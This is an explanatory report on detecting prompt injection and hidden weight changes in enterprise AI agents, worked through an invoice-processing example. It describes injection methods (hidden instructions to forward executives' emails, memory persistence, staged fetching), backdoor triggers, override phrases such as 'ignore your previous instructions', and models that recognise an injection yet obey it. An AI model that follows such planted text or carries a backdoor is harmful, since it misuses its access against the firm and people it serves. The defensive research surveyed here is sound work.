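# Detecting prompt injection and hidden changes to model weights in enterprise AI

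## Prompt injection, changed weights and what it takes to detect them

Companies and public bodies use large language models, programs that generate text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, to read documents, answer customers and carry out office work. An organisation can lose control of a model through prompt injection or a hidden weight change, and both are easy to miss. Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its user or operator. A hidden weight change is a change to a deployed model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, made without telling the organisation. Security researchers have used the term "prompt injection" since 2022, and the Center for Internet Security's *Prompt Injections* (2026) describes it as a threat to American state and local governments that is likely increasing. Hidden weight changes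 have received less attention.

An agent is a model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as email, search or a database. For example, the accounts department of a manufacturing firm might use an agent to process invoices from suppliers. The agent opens each invoice, compares it with the firm's purchase orders, and emails either a payment request to the finance team or a question to the supplier. Nobody at the firm reads every invoice, because the agent is there to save them that work.

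### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. This probability is written P(next token | x, θ), where x is all the text so far and θ is the model's weights. Prompt injection changes the model's behaviour by changing x, while a weight change does so by changing θ.

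In the invoice agent, x comes from several sources. The firm's developers wrote the system prompt, which contains the standing instructions. An employee typed a request to process the morning's invoices. A supplier wrote the invoice, which arrives as tool output, the text a tool returns to the agent. The software around the model joins all of this into a single sequence of tokens. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024) observed in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting* that the model then cannot distinguish which sections came from which source. Gupta and Tembey (2026) describe much the same problem in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, where trusted and untrusted text pass through the same layers of the network with no hard boundary between them. Developers can put labels around the invoice or warn the model not to obey it, but these labels and warnings are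 more tokens in the same sequence. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes them as useful but says they do not create a hard security boundary.

Older software had a similar flaw and largely got rid of it. In SQL injection, a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the text is never treated as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that current language models cannot make that separation because they only predict the next token. On this view, there may never be a complete fix, and organisations should work on reducing the risk and the damage. The 2026 survey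 offers a little more hope. It mentions non-executable blocks of data and typed regions of context, but these are research directions, still some way from anything an organisation can install.

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by who carries it out. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the person using the model, such as an employee who tells the invoice agent to disregard the approval limit and pay a friend's company. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who controls something the model will read while working, such as an email, web page or database record. A supplier, or a thief who has got into a supplier's mailbox, can add a line to an invoice in white type on a white background, telling the model to forward the finance director's recent emails to an outside address. The employee doesn't see the line, but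 the model receives it with the rest of the text. NIST describes a similar case, in which a model inside an email program forwards messages to an attacker's inbox, and points out that the victim is often the model's own user.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. They found that Bing's chat service would act on text hidden from the user in a web page it was reading for them. They also described injections that work in stages, where a short instruction tells the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere, and injections that get copied into an agent's memory and so outlast the document that carried them. Keeping an agent off the public internet does not remove the problem. *AI Insights*, UK government guidance updated in March 2026, warns that internal systems are vulnerable too. An agent that processes invoices, for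 example, reads text written by outsiders.

An injection can be present without succeeding. Gupta and Tembey ran 2,000 injected prompts on each of two openly available models, and 800 succeeded on one and 569 on the other. These figures don't estimate real-world success rates, because the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions. A detector may flag every tampered document or only hijacked replies, and a firm should know which kind it has bought. A model may also notice an attack and still not resist it. Gupta and Tembey cite earlier work by Dong and colleagues, who examined 634 turns in which an internal probe had correctly flagged an injection in a small Qwen model. In 47% of those turns, the model explicitly recognised the risk but failed to act defensively.

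### What can change a model's answers

Training sets the weights, of which a large model has many billions. Afterwards they sit in a file, and they stay as they are until someone alters or replaces it. Several things can then change what the model answers:

- Retraining, or its smaller form fine-tuning, continues the learning process on new examples and typically shifts all the weights a little. A model's maker may do this for good reasons, such as closing a security hole.
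- A LoRA adapter is a small set of added weights that changes a model's behaviour without retraining the whole model. It leaves a faint trace. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, measured how far one training step moved a small Qwen model from its original weights, and found the distance about 3,000 times shorter with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning.
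- Quantisation stores the weights at lower precision, for instance in 8 bits each instead of 16, which saves memory and money. Customers are unlikely to notice from test scores. When Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, compared a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with its 8-bit version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the score went from 78.2% to 77.8%.
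- Direct tampering means that someone with access to the file edits it or swaps it. The main worry is a backdoor, behaviour built into the weights that appears only when a particular trigger is present. The invoice agent might work perfectly except when an invoice contains a certain reference number, which it then always approves. The tampering can also happen before the firm ever gets the model: attackers can publish a poisoned one for others to build on, and NIST reports that backdoors can survive a customer's own fine-tuning.
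- Serving changes affect the software, hardware, settings or system prompt around a model and leave the weights as they were.

A provider can also replace the model with a smaller one from the same family or with a distilled one, meaning a model trained to imitate the original. For the customer, either replacement is a hidden weight change. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists distillation among the things that can happen to a deployed model.

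Answers also vary when nothing has changed. Most systems choose each token partly at random. The token probabilities themselves fluctuate too, because a provider processes many customers' requests together and spreads them over different machines. Some providers return log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities a model gives to possible next tokens) with an answer. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 over two weeks and found that these values fluctuated around an average throughout. One odd reply is therefore very weak evidence of a change, so a monitor has to compare many earlier samples with many later ones.

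### Why injection and changed weights get confused

Suppose the invoice agent starts approving payments to one supplier whose bank details have recently changed, and each time writes a courteous, well-formed email to the finance team. The cause could be an injection in the supplier's invoice template, a backdoor triggered by the supplier's name, or a serving change that cut off the part of the system prompt about bank details. None of these would crash a program or produce an error message, because the model would still be generating plausible text as usual.

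Even a model's maker can struggle to see that something is wrong. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (on faults in 2025) and *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (on faults in 2026) describe serving changes that led to user complaints, which staff could not at first distinguish from the usual ones.

To tell whether a suspect invoice contains an injection or triggers a backdoor, it is better to replay the same input, including the agent's memory, on a copy of the model that the firm has good reason to trust than to remove the invoice and see whether the behaviour stops. An injection will usually work on the trusted copy too, whereas a backdoor will not. Removing the invoice can mislead because it may also remove the backdoor's trigger, which makes an altered model seem unaltered. An injection that has reached the agent's memory, meanwhile, can persist without the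 invoice. If the firm has no trusted copy, it has to judge by which cause is more likely. That is injection, which, as Greshake and colleagues note, takes less skill than a backdoor and almost no control over the model.

### Three arrangements for running a model

Whether a trusted copy exists depends on how the firm gets its model. If the firm uses a closed model through its maker's API, the interface through which programs send text and receive answers, it sees the returned text and, with some makers, log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that in March 2025 OpenAI returned log probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens and Anthropic returned none. The firm cannot read the weights or observe the model's internal activity, and it has no independent copy of the model for comparison. The best it can do is compare the model's current answers with its past ones.

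Many firms instead use an open-weight model, one whose weights anybody may download, and pay a third-party host to run it. Anyone with the hardware can run a reference copy, but the firm cannot see which file the host has loaded or at what precision. It has to compare the host's answers and log probabilities with those of the reference copy. Chauvin and colleagues found that only 23% of the endpoints (individual model services) they could reach through OpenRouter, a large gateway to such hosts, returned log probabilities on request. Different hosts' software also produces slightly different output from identical weights, so the firm cannot expect an exact match.

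A firm that runs the model itself can check the file directly and read the internal signals that Gupta and Tembey study, which no API customer can do. It also has to guard the file, including against its own staff.

Who runs the model matters less for detecting prompt injection than for detecting changed weights. In all three cases, if the firm runs the software around the agent, it has the invoices and the record of every tool call, and can inspect both. When somebody else runs the model, the firm lacks only the model's internal signals.

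### How good a detector has to be

A detector is a program that classifies text, actions or a model's internal activity as suspicious or not. Its true-positive rate is the share of real attacks or changes that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. A firm cannot work out from these two rates alone what share of alarms will be real, because that also depends on the base rate, which is how common attacks or changes are among everything the detector examines.

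Suppose the agent reads 10,000 invoices a month and ten of them contain an injection, a base rate of 0.1% invented for this example. A detector with a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1% would catch nine of the ten, but it would also flag about 100 of the 9,990 harmless invoices. Only one alarm in twelve would be real, and the clerk who checks them would soon expect alarms to be false. With a false-positive rate of 0.1%, there would be about ten false alarms and nine real ones.

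The same difficulty is greater in weight monitoring, because checks are frequent and changes are rare. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year of observation. With 8,760 hourly checks a year, a false-positive rate of 1% would produce about 88 false alarms per endpoint, against fewer than one real change. The researchers therefore reported a change only when their statistic was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and also large in absolute terms, a threshold strict enough to miss small changes.

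### Time to detect

Time to detect is the time from the start of an attack or change until someone responsible knows about it. It has four parts: the interval between checks, the delay until the alarm, triage (someone reads the alarm and decides whether to investigate) and confirmation of what happened.

In this example, a third-party host runs the model behind the invoice agent and loads altered weights at 18:00 on a Friday. The firm monitors the model as Chauvin and colleagues did. Once an hour, it sends a one-letter prompt, records the log probabilities for the first token of the reply, and compares the average of the latest 24 samples with that of the previous 24. After k checks of the altered model, k of the latest 24 samples come from it, so the gap between the averages is roughly k/24 of its full size. A big change crosses the alarm threshold within hours, but the change in this example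 is only just big enough to trigger the alarm, so detecting it takes all 24 hourly checks.

| Part | What happens | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Interval between checks | The first check of the altered model runs at 19:00 on Friday | 1 |
| Delay until the alarm | After 23 more checks the alarm goes off, at 18:00 on Saturday | 23 |
| Triage | An engineer reads the alarm at 09:00 on Monday and by noon has ruled out the firm's own edits | 42 |
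| Confirmation | The firm tests against its own copy and gets an answer from the host by noon on Wednesday | 48 |
| Total | | 114 |

That is just under five days. For comparison, intruders in ordinary computer networks went undiscovered for a median of 14 days in cases that the security company Mandiant investigated in 2025 (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*).

Even if the firm sent its prompt every minute, the total would still be 114 hours, because the alarm would go off at 18:24 on Friday and the engineer comes in on Monday. Having an engineer on call over the weekend would cut the total by 39 hours. The 48 hours for confirmation may well be optimistic. When Chauvin and colleagues asked providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not answer, and Lambda and Nebius AI replied that they could not share details. A firm that gets such a reply may never learn why its model's answers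 shifted.

A prompt injection detector that reads every invoice before the agent does has no gap between checks and raises its alarm almost immediately. But the agent may send its email seconds later, long before anyone looks at the alarm, so the software has to hold the invoice or the email until someone does.

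## Screening text before the model acts on it

In screening, a detector scores every tool output before it reaches the agent, and the software withholds whatever looks like an injection. Software that can hold an invoice until a clerk has looked at it can also hold a tool output for the fraction of a second the detector needs. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, calls a small screening model the cheapest defence to deploy, because the firm changes neither the agent nor the model behind it. Customers of a closed API, who can change little else, can therefore use it too. Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues report in *LlamaFirewall* (2025) that Meta runs a screen of this kind in production.

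The best argument for screening is that it happens before the agent reads the text. If the screen flags a hidden instruction in an invoice, the agent has not yet acted on it, so there is no email to recall or payment to reverse.

When a detector flags harmless text, though, the employee loses the task, because in the arrangement Liu describes, the software either drops the flagged text or stops the task and asks a person. Agents usually read several tool outputs per task, and each one adds to the chance of a false alarm. If a detector wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs, and its errors are independent, a harmless task with n outputs gets blocked with probability 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. If f is 1% and the task has five outputs, that probability is 4.9%.

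### Small classifiers

A classifier is a model that returns a label instead of writing text. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M* documents a widely used one with 86 million weights and a smaller version with 22 million. Both accept at most 512 tokens, so the software splits a longer invoice into pieces and scans them in parallel. The classifier gives each piece two scores, one for "benign" and one for "malicious", which the software converts into probabilities. By default, the software chooses the more probable label, which is equivalent to a threshold of 0.5. The natural rule is to flag the invoice if the "malicious" probability of any piece exceeds that threshold.

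"Malicious" here covers only text that explicitly tries to override earlier instructions, whether or not the attempt is harmful or likely to work. The first Prompt Guard also had a label for text that might cause a model to follow instructions by accident, but Meta dropped it as too broad to be useful. "Ignore your previous instructions" is therefore easy to catch. But a detector built to this definition could reasonably let through a line saying that the finance team has already approved the supplier's new bank details, because that line doesn't try to override any instructions.

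A firm can also choose its own threshold. To get a false-positive rate of 1%, it scores a large batch of harmless texts and sets the threshold so that one in a hundred scores above it. At that setting, Meta measured a true-positive rate of 97.5% for the larger version and 88.7% for the smaller, compared with 21.2% for the first Prompt Guard. Meta attributes the improvement to a new training objective that penalises overconfidence on harmless text. But the test used English jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safety training and look little like a doctored invoice. Meta also tested the larger version on AgentDojo, a benchmark closer to the invoice agent's situation, which simulates banking, travel, Slack and office agents with injections planted in their data. There it prevented 81.2% of attacks at a threshold that reduced the agents' usefulness by 3%. Neither test reliably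 predicts performance in another setting, since Liu compared fifteen detectors and found that rankings on one benchmark transferred poorly to the next.

Computing costs are negligible. The larger version screens a full 512-token piece in 92.4 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor, and the smaller one takes 19.3. Groq's *llama prompt guard 2 86m* lists a hosted price of $0.04 per million tokens. If the firm's 10,000 monthly invoices average 2,000 tokens each, screening them all costs 80 cents a month, far less than paying a clerk to read the hundred or so false alarms.

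### A second model as judge

A classifier like Prompt Guard 2 gets the invoice but not the employee's request. A sentence like "send a copy to the address below" can be routine in one task and an attack in another. A general-purpose model can take both the invoice and the request and compare them.

Liu gives the judge model the user's request and one tool output, and asks whether the output contains an attempt to steer the assistant towards anything outside that request. The score is the probability that the first token of the reply is "Yes" relative to "No", or P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No)), counting variant spellings of each word together. Because the score is continuous, the firm can choose where to set a threshold. Calculating it requires log probabilities, and if the provider withholds them, the firm gets only a "Yes" or "No" answer.

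Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PromptArmor*, ask an ordinary commercial model to identify any injected prompt in the text and copy it out, rather than give the text a score. Their software then searches the original for the copied words, allowing for differences in spacing and punctuation, deletes them and passes the rest to the agent. The agent still processes the invoice, which answers much of the objection about lost tasks.

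The test used AgentDojo, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. Without the defence, at least one of four standard attacks got the agent to carry out the attacker's task in 54.5% of cases. With GPT-4.1 also acting as the judge, that fell to zero. With o4-mini as the judge, the agent completed 76% of its users' tasks under attack, compared with 64% without the defence.

GPT-4.1 was easy to hijack as an agent but good at spotting the hijacking as a judge, probably because it was asked a different question in each role. As an agent it read text for tasks to carry out, while as a judge it checked for instructions that did not belong. Another possibility is that it had memorised the benchmark during training. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving it the beginnings of AgentDojo samples, and it completed only 3.5% of them closely enough to suggest memorisation.

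All three of the newer judges missed fewer than 1% of injections and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless tool outputs, but the differences between them still matter at the firm's volume. GPT-4o wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless outputs and GPT-4.1 flagged 0.56%. If those rates held for the firm's 9,990 harmless invoices, GPT-4o would raise seven false alarms a month and GPT-4.1 would raise 56. With ten real injections a month, more than half of GPT-4o's alarms would be genuine, compared with one in twelve in the earlier example.

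A judge has to be fairly large to work this well. Shi and colleagues tried three sizes of the open-weight Qwen3 model. The smallest, with 0.6 billion weights, flagged 63% of harmless outputs. When they let it reason before answering, it instead missed 76% of attacks. The 8-billion version missed 16% of attacks with reasoning and 27% without, while the 32-billion version made almost no errors with or without reasoning. So the firm pays for a call to a capable model on every tool output, and the agent waits for the reply. The judge also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker who knows about the judge can try to write text that fools it.

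### A detector trained to be fooled

DataSentinel, a detector from 2025, uses a model's vulnerability to injections to detect them. It instructs a separate detection model to output a secret key, then adds the suspect text after the instruction. The text counts as clean if the model returns the key. Otherwise, something in the text has overridden the instruction, and DataSentinel flags it. Users don't need to set a threshold because the result depends only on whether the key is returned.

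An attacker could try to write an injection that hijacks the agent but still lets the detection model return its key. DataSentinel's developers built that possibility into the training, as a game between two sides:

min over θ, max over z, of L(θ, z)

Here z is the injection, θ is the detection model's weights, and L measures how badly the detector performs. Training alternates between two steps. The first searches for injections that the current detector misses, and the second adjusts the weights so that those injections make the model fail to output its key. The developers were thus deliberately making the detection model easier to hijack, which would be a serious flaw in an agent.

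DataSentinel's results vary widely. On AgentDojo, Shi and colleagues found a false-positive rate of only 0.10%, but it missed 49% of the injections. In *PVDetector*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) ran it on questions from users of a cooking assistant, and it flagged about 40% of the harmless ones. They suggest that DataSentinel may react to any instruction, including a user's question. That seems right for the cooking assistant, but it can't fully explain the results, because DataSentinel raised no false alarms on questions to a career adviser. Each check took 1.45 seconds on their hardware, compared with 0.05 seconds for Prompt Guard 2.

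### Reading the model's attention and activations

A firm that runs its own model can look at what happens inside it as it processes the invoice. Before producing each token, the model weighs the earlier tokens by relevance. The units that do the weighing are called attention heads, and Attention Tracker uses them as a detector. Gupta and Tembey set it up by comparing 30 normal sentences with 30 containing a simple injection, and keeping the heads whose attention moved clearly away from the trusted instruction. That left 19 heads in a Qwen model and 12 in a Gemma model, both with open weights. For a new input, each head's focus is

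focus = A(trusted) / (A(trusted) + A(untrusted)),

where A(trusted) is the attention that goes to the employee's request and A(untrusted) the attention that goes to the invoice. The score is one minus the average focus, so it rises as the invoice draws attention away from the request. The firm sets the threshold from harmless samples.

The method does not require a second model, but it is slow. Wang and colleagues measured 1.59 seconds per check. This is probably partly because the fast software normally used to compute attention does not return the attention weights, so the firm has to run a slower version.

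Other detectors use activations, the numbers a model computes at each layer. PIShield, for instance, takes the activations at the last token of the prompt from a single layer and feeds them to a logistic regression, a formula that turns a weighted sum into a probability. Gupta and Tembey fitted the regression on 680 pairs of clean and injected prompts. PIShield needs only one pass through the model and no generated text, so the software can stop the agent before it replies.

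### Checking an agent against its own policy

Wang and colleagues make the problem smaller. Many company agents have one job, and their system prompts forbid everything else. A detector for such an agent does not have to recognise attacks in general, only requests that break that agent's rules. Their main test agent, RecipeMaster, answers questions about cooking. In one example, an attacker tells it that its mission is complete and asks for a reason to recycle. The model remarks that recycling is outside its original scope and then gives the reason anyway. The researchers suspected that the conflict also leaves a mark in the activations, even when the attack works, and PVDetector looks for that mark:

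1. The developer collects 30 pairs of queries, each with one forbidden query and one allowed query, and runs them through the model.
2. At every layer l, the software records the activations h at the last token. It subtracts the allowed query's activations from the forbidden query's and averages over the pairs: v_l = (1/30) Σ (h⁺ − h⁻). The result is a direction that points from "allowed" to "forbidden".
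3. For a new input x, the score at layer l is how far its activations lie along that direction: s_l(x) = h_l(x) · v_l / ‖v_l‖.
4. The software combines the scores from the layers that separate forbidden from allowed queries at least as well as the final layer does.
5. It flags the input if the total exceeds a threshold, chosen so that at most 1% of 100 harmless queries would exceed it.

None of these steps uses example attacks, so the method does not require the attacker's wording to be known in advance. An attack lowers a forbidden query's score, but in the later layers the score stays well above those of harmless queries. In tests of five attacks on RecipeMaster with three open-weight models, PVDetector missed at most 0.33% of any attack. Prompt Guard 2 raised no false alarms on the same queries but missed up to 98.67% of one attack, in which the attacker pretends that the original task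 is finished. PVDetector took 0.11 seconds per check.

The results for false alarms are weaker. With a target of 1%, the actual rates ranged from 0.34% to 2.68% on RecipeMaster and reached 3.67% for an agent that monitors a factory line and may read data but not change it. A hundred harmless queries are too few to set a threshold reliably for a 1% rate, because the threshold depends on the one or two highest scores. A firm with thousands of old invoices could use them to set it more accurately.

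The test was also easier than real use. The researchers kept only the on-topic queries that the agent accepted and the off-topic queries that it refused, which removed the borderline cases where a policy detector would struggle most. The attacks also came from the user's side, mostly as typed questions, which leaves a serious gap for the invoice agent. A hidden instruction to approve a payment falls within that agent's job, so it breaks no rule about subject matter. PVDetector missed none of the attacks on the factory agent, whose policy concerned permitted actions rather than topics. Something similar might work for a rule that only employees may authorise payments, but the detector would have to recognise who wrote a sentence as well as what it requests.

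Each agent also needs its own pairs. When Wang and colleagues used the directions from a trip-planning agent to protect RecipeMaster on a Llama model, PVDetector missed one attack 27% of the time. Thirty pairs are quick to write.

### Injections that are present and injections that are obeyed

A detector that is good at finding injections can still be poor at finding the ones that do damage. Gupta and Tembey tested this with five methods that read a model's internal activity. They scored each method separately on attacks the model obeyed and attacks it did not, comparing both groups with the same 1,000 harmless prompts. Their measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless prompt. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

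| Method | What it measures | Qwen: obeyed | Qwen: not obeyed | Gemma: obeyed | Gemma: not obeyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Whether the prompt resembles injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-Lens | Whether attack-related concepts are active | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
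| Role Confusion | Whether untrusted text resembles a system message internally | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Exposure probe (Dong and colleagues) | Whether the agent has just met an injection | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.855 | 0.615 |

PIShield and J-Lens did better on the attacks that failed, while the other three detectors did better on those that worked. In Gupta and Tembey's explanation, a blatant injection is easy for the model to recognise and, for the same reason, easy to refuse, while a subtler one leaves a weaker trace of recognition but influences the reply more. Attention Tracker picks up that influence more directly, because a model that follows an instruction injected into an invoice has to draw on the invoice to compose its answer.

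This means that a presence detector is more likely to miss the attacks that succeed. A good overall detection rate can therefore hide a poor rate on the attacks that cost the firm money, especially if the test set is full of crude attacks that the model would have refused anyway. Detecting presence is still useful, because a tampered invoice is evidence that someone is attacking the firm, even if the agent didn't follow the injected instructions.

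An extra sentence that the researchers added to some attacks can't explain Attention Tracker's advantage on successful ones. They added it when they replaced some failed attacks with stronger versions. It told the model to treat the embedded instruction as the controlling request, and it could attract attention by itself. Attacks with this sentence made up 234 of the 569 successful attacks on Gemma, enough to distort the result, but only 53 of 800 on Qwen, where the advantage was just as large. Other differences in wording or length between successful and failed attacks might explain the advantage. The study also covers only two fairly small models, uses adapted versions of some methods, and labels untrusted text more clearly than real agents often do. It sets no thresholds, so its figures can't be used to calculate the number of false alarms.

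Work by Qin and colleagues, cited by Gupta and Tembey, independently supports the distinction. They trained separate probes on six models to detect whether a prompt contained an injection and to predict whether the attack would succeed. The probe trained to detect injections separated injected from clean prompts perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000, but reached only 0.707 when used to predict which attacks would succeed. A probe trained on attack outcomes reached 0.953. A firm can therefore train a probe to catch successful attacks directly if it runs the model itself and has enough examples of attacks that worked on it.

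### From a new attack to a deployed rule

All of these detectors depend in some way on past experience, and attackers keep inventing new attacks. Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, accept that no known method stops them all. At Cisco, they treat prompt injection much as antivirus companies treat malware. They expect some attacks to get through at first and try to shorten the time until the detector catches them.

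Every night, their system collects the past day's research papers, security blogs and vulnerability reports. It gives each item a priority from 0 to 5:

P = (T + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

T is the priority of the attack technique, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E is how easy the attack is to carry out. Items that score above a cut-off go to a human analyst, with a draft report written by a language model. Preprints get a low credibility score because nobody has reviewed them and some of the attacks they describe are theoretical. The low score saves analysts time, but it could delay the response to a practical attack that first appears in a preprint.

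The quick response is a signature, a text pattern written in YARA. Analysts originally used this language to describe malware. A signature might flag any document that contains "note to AI systems" together with either "disregard" or "override". An analyst writes the signature, and the software tests it on a large store of past prompts to show what else it would have blocked. The signature then goes through a staging environment and is released to customers in steps. Swanda and colleagues describe this process as rapid but don't say how many hours it takes. The nightly collection alone can take up to a day, and the item then waits for an analyst. A signature is predictable and easy to withdraw, but new wording will usually get past it.

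Retraining the classifier gives broader protection but takes longer. The team adds the new attack technique to a generator, which applies it to many harmful requests to produce training examples without waiting for real victims. The retrained model then runs in shadow mode, scoring prompts without blocking anything, while staff compare its decisions with those of the current version. The team moves customers over gradually and keeps the old version available in case something goes wrong. The release process takes several days to weeks, in addition to training time. Swanda and colleagues are right to be cautious, because a retrained model can start blocking text it used to pass, which could stop a customer's invoices from being processed even when there is no attack.

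None of this starts until somebody publishes or reports the attack, so an injection that one thief uses quietly against one firm's suppliers may never enter the queue.

A firm can also write its own rules. Chennabasappa and colleagues designed their toolkit so that any developer who can write a text pattern or a prompt can update its scanners. With a judge model, the update may be a single added sentence, and it can take effect the same afternoon. But small edits can have large effects. When Shi and colleagues added a definition of prompt injection to the instructions of an older judge, GPT-3.5, the share of attacks it missed fell from 60% to 16%, but its false-positive rate rose from 0.06% to 11%. On the firm's invoices, that would raise the number of false alarms from six a month to more than a thousand, so even a one-sentence change needs a trial run on old invoices before use.

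## Watching and limiting what an agent does

An attacker can reword an injection as often as necessary, and any new wording may get past a screen. But to steal money or emails, the attacker needs the agent to make a tool call, which leaves less room for variation. Every tool call consists of a tool's name, such as `send_email`, and its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. Shi, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Progent* that tool calls are therefore the natural place for security checks, since ordinary software can compare names and arguments with a rule without interpreting prose.

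In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) argue that, for an agent with tools, prompt injection is a problem of authorisation rather than content. They see some value in text detectors, but only as one layer of defence, because no detector can guarantee protection against an adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and revises the attack until it works. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey, calls this weakness by an older name, the confused deputy, which means a program with legitimate authority that an outsider tricks into misusing it. For example, a thief with no access to a firm's mail system might doctor an invoice to trick an agent into misusing its own access.

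### From an invoice to an outgoing email

In the invoice example, the hidden line is an instruction to send the finance director's emails to an outside address. The agent normally opens an invoice, looks up the purchase order and sends one email. Suppose the firm has also given it access to the whole mail system, and it follows the hidden instruction.

| Tool call | What the agent does | Signal |
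|---|---|---|
| `read_invoice` | Opens the doctored invoice | None, since this happens with every invoice |
| `search_mail` | Searches the finance director's mailbox | An unexpected tool, and a sensitive operation soon after untrusted reading |
| `send_email` | Sends what it found to the outside address | A new destination |
| `write_memory` | Saves a note to do the same next month | A write to memory that originates in an invoice |
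| `find_order`, `send_email` | Finishes the invoice as usual | An unusual sequence, with three extra calls in the middle |

The employee sees a correctly processed invoice, so the record of tool calls may be the only sign that anything happened.

Each of these signals produces many false alarms on its own. Suppose, with invented figures, that the agent handles 10,000 invoices a month. It has a good reason to write to a new address for 2% of them, because the firm has a new supplier, and to search a mailbox for 0.5%, because an order number is missing. Rules that flag these two actions would raise 200 and 50 false alarms a month. If the actions were independent, only one harmless invoice a month would trigger both rules, on average. They probably aren't quite independent, since new suppliers are more likely to leave out order numbers, but a clerk could still check every invoice that triggers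 both.

### What the logs have to contain

*Input threats*, guidance from the security non-profit OWASP, lists what a firm should log. For each tool call, this includes the tool's name, its arguments, the identity the agent used, whether a person approved the call, and an identifier linking it to other calls in the same task. For each write to memory, the log should show what was written, when, by which agent and from what source. If software allows or refuses calls, the log should include each decision and the reason for it. The agent must not be able to alter the log.

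The arguments in an agent's tool calls often contain private correspondence, so OWASP lets firms store a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text, instead of the text. An investigator can use the hash of an email address to check whether the agent has written to that address before, but can't tell from the hash whether the address differs by one letter from a real supplier's, which would also be useful to know.

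Most firms already have network tools that record connections and endpoint tools that watch the programs on each computer. In this example, they would show the invoice software logging in under its own account and sending a message through the firm's own mail server. There is no malware or stolen password, and the software is allowed to take every step. *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) distinguishes between a valid call, which has the right form, and a call that is authorised for its task, purpose and destination. Network and endpoint tools cannot tell the two apart, because checking authorisation means comparing the call with the employee's request and the invoice. NHI Management Group similarly says that infrastructure monitoring can show that an agent called a tool but not why. It also reports that only 44% of organisations have any policies for managing AI agents.

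Some models write out their reasoning before they act, which can help explain a strange tool call. But OWASP warns that this reasoning is also model output and is not guaranteed to match the computation behind the decision.

### Where a longer attack can be noticed

Some attacks go well beyond a single email. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) calls them promptware, meaning malware made of prompts, and divides them into seven stages. The table applies these stages to the invoice agent.

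| Stage | What it could look like here | What the firm could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The hidden line enters the model's input | Nothing yet in the agent's actions |
| Privilege escalation | The text persuades the model to ignore its restrictions | Calls that the agent normally never attempts |
| Reconnaissance | The model lists the mailboxes and files it can reach | A run of searches unrelated to the invoice |
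| Persistence | The agent saves the instruction in its memory | A memory write soon after reading an invoice |
| Command and control | The agent keeps fetching new instructions from a web page | Repeated visits to an address no invoice requires |
| Lateral movement | The agent copies the injection into emails that other agents read | Outgoing text that closely resembles incoming text |
| Actions on objective | The agent sends out the emails or approves a payment | A new destination, or planted data leaving the firm |

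The planted data in the last row is a canary token, a unique string that a firm puts among its sensitive records and that no legitimate task would send anywhere. It is inexpensive and produces few false alarms, but it goes off only after the agent has accessed the records. To counter persistence, Brodt and colleagues suggest having a person confirm each write to long-term memory. They found no countermeasure designed for reconnaissance.

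A review of 36 incidents and studies from February 2023 to January 2026, many of them demonstrations by researchers, found that 22 reached four or more stages of an attack. None of those 22 dated from 2023, and none went beyond five stages. In one case from October 2024, an injection saved instructions in ChatGPT's memory that made ChatGPT repeatedly check pages on the code-sharing site GitHub for new commands. A log of memory writes and web requests would have given several chances to detect the attack.

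Short attacks give defenders fewer chances to catch them. An injection that triggers something the agent does anyway, such as approving a payment, needs no jailbreak or foothold in memory, so the attack goes straight from the first stage to the last. An injection can also include an instruction to act only later in the conversation, so a rule about sensitive operations "soon after" the agent reads untrusted content should apply for the rest of the session.

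### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

The easiest way to restrict an agent is to write the restrictions into its system prompt. *Prompts Don't Protect* (2026) tested this on three models by giving each a list of the tools it was allowed to use. Up to 37% of adversarial attempts still succeeded. A proxy that hid forbidden tools from the model and checked every call again reduced unauthorised calls to zero. The proxy enforces the restrictions outside the model, so they hold regardless of what text the model has processed.

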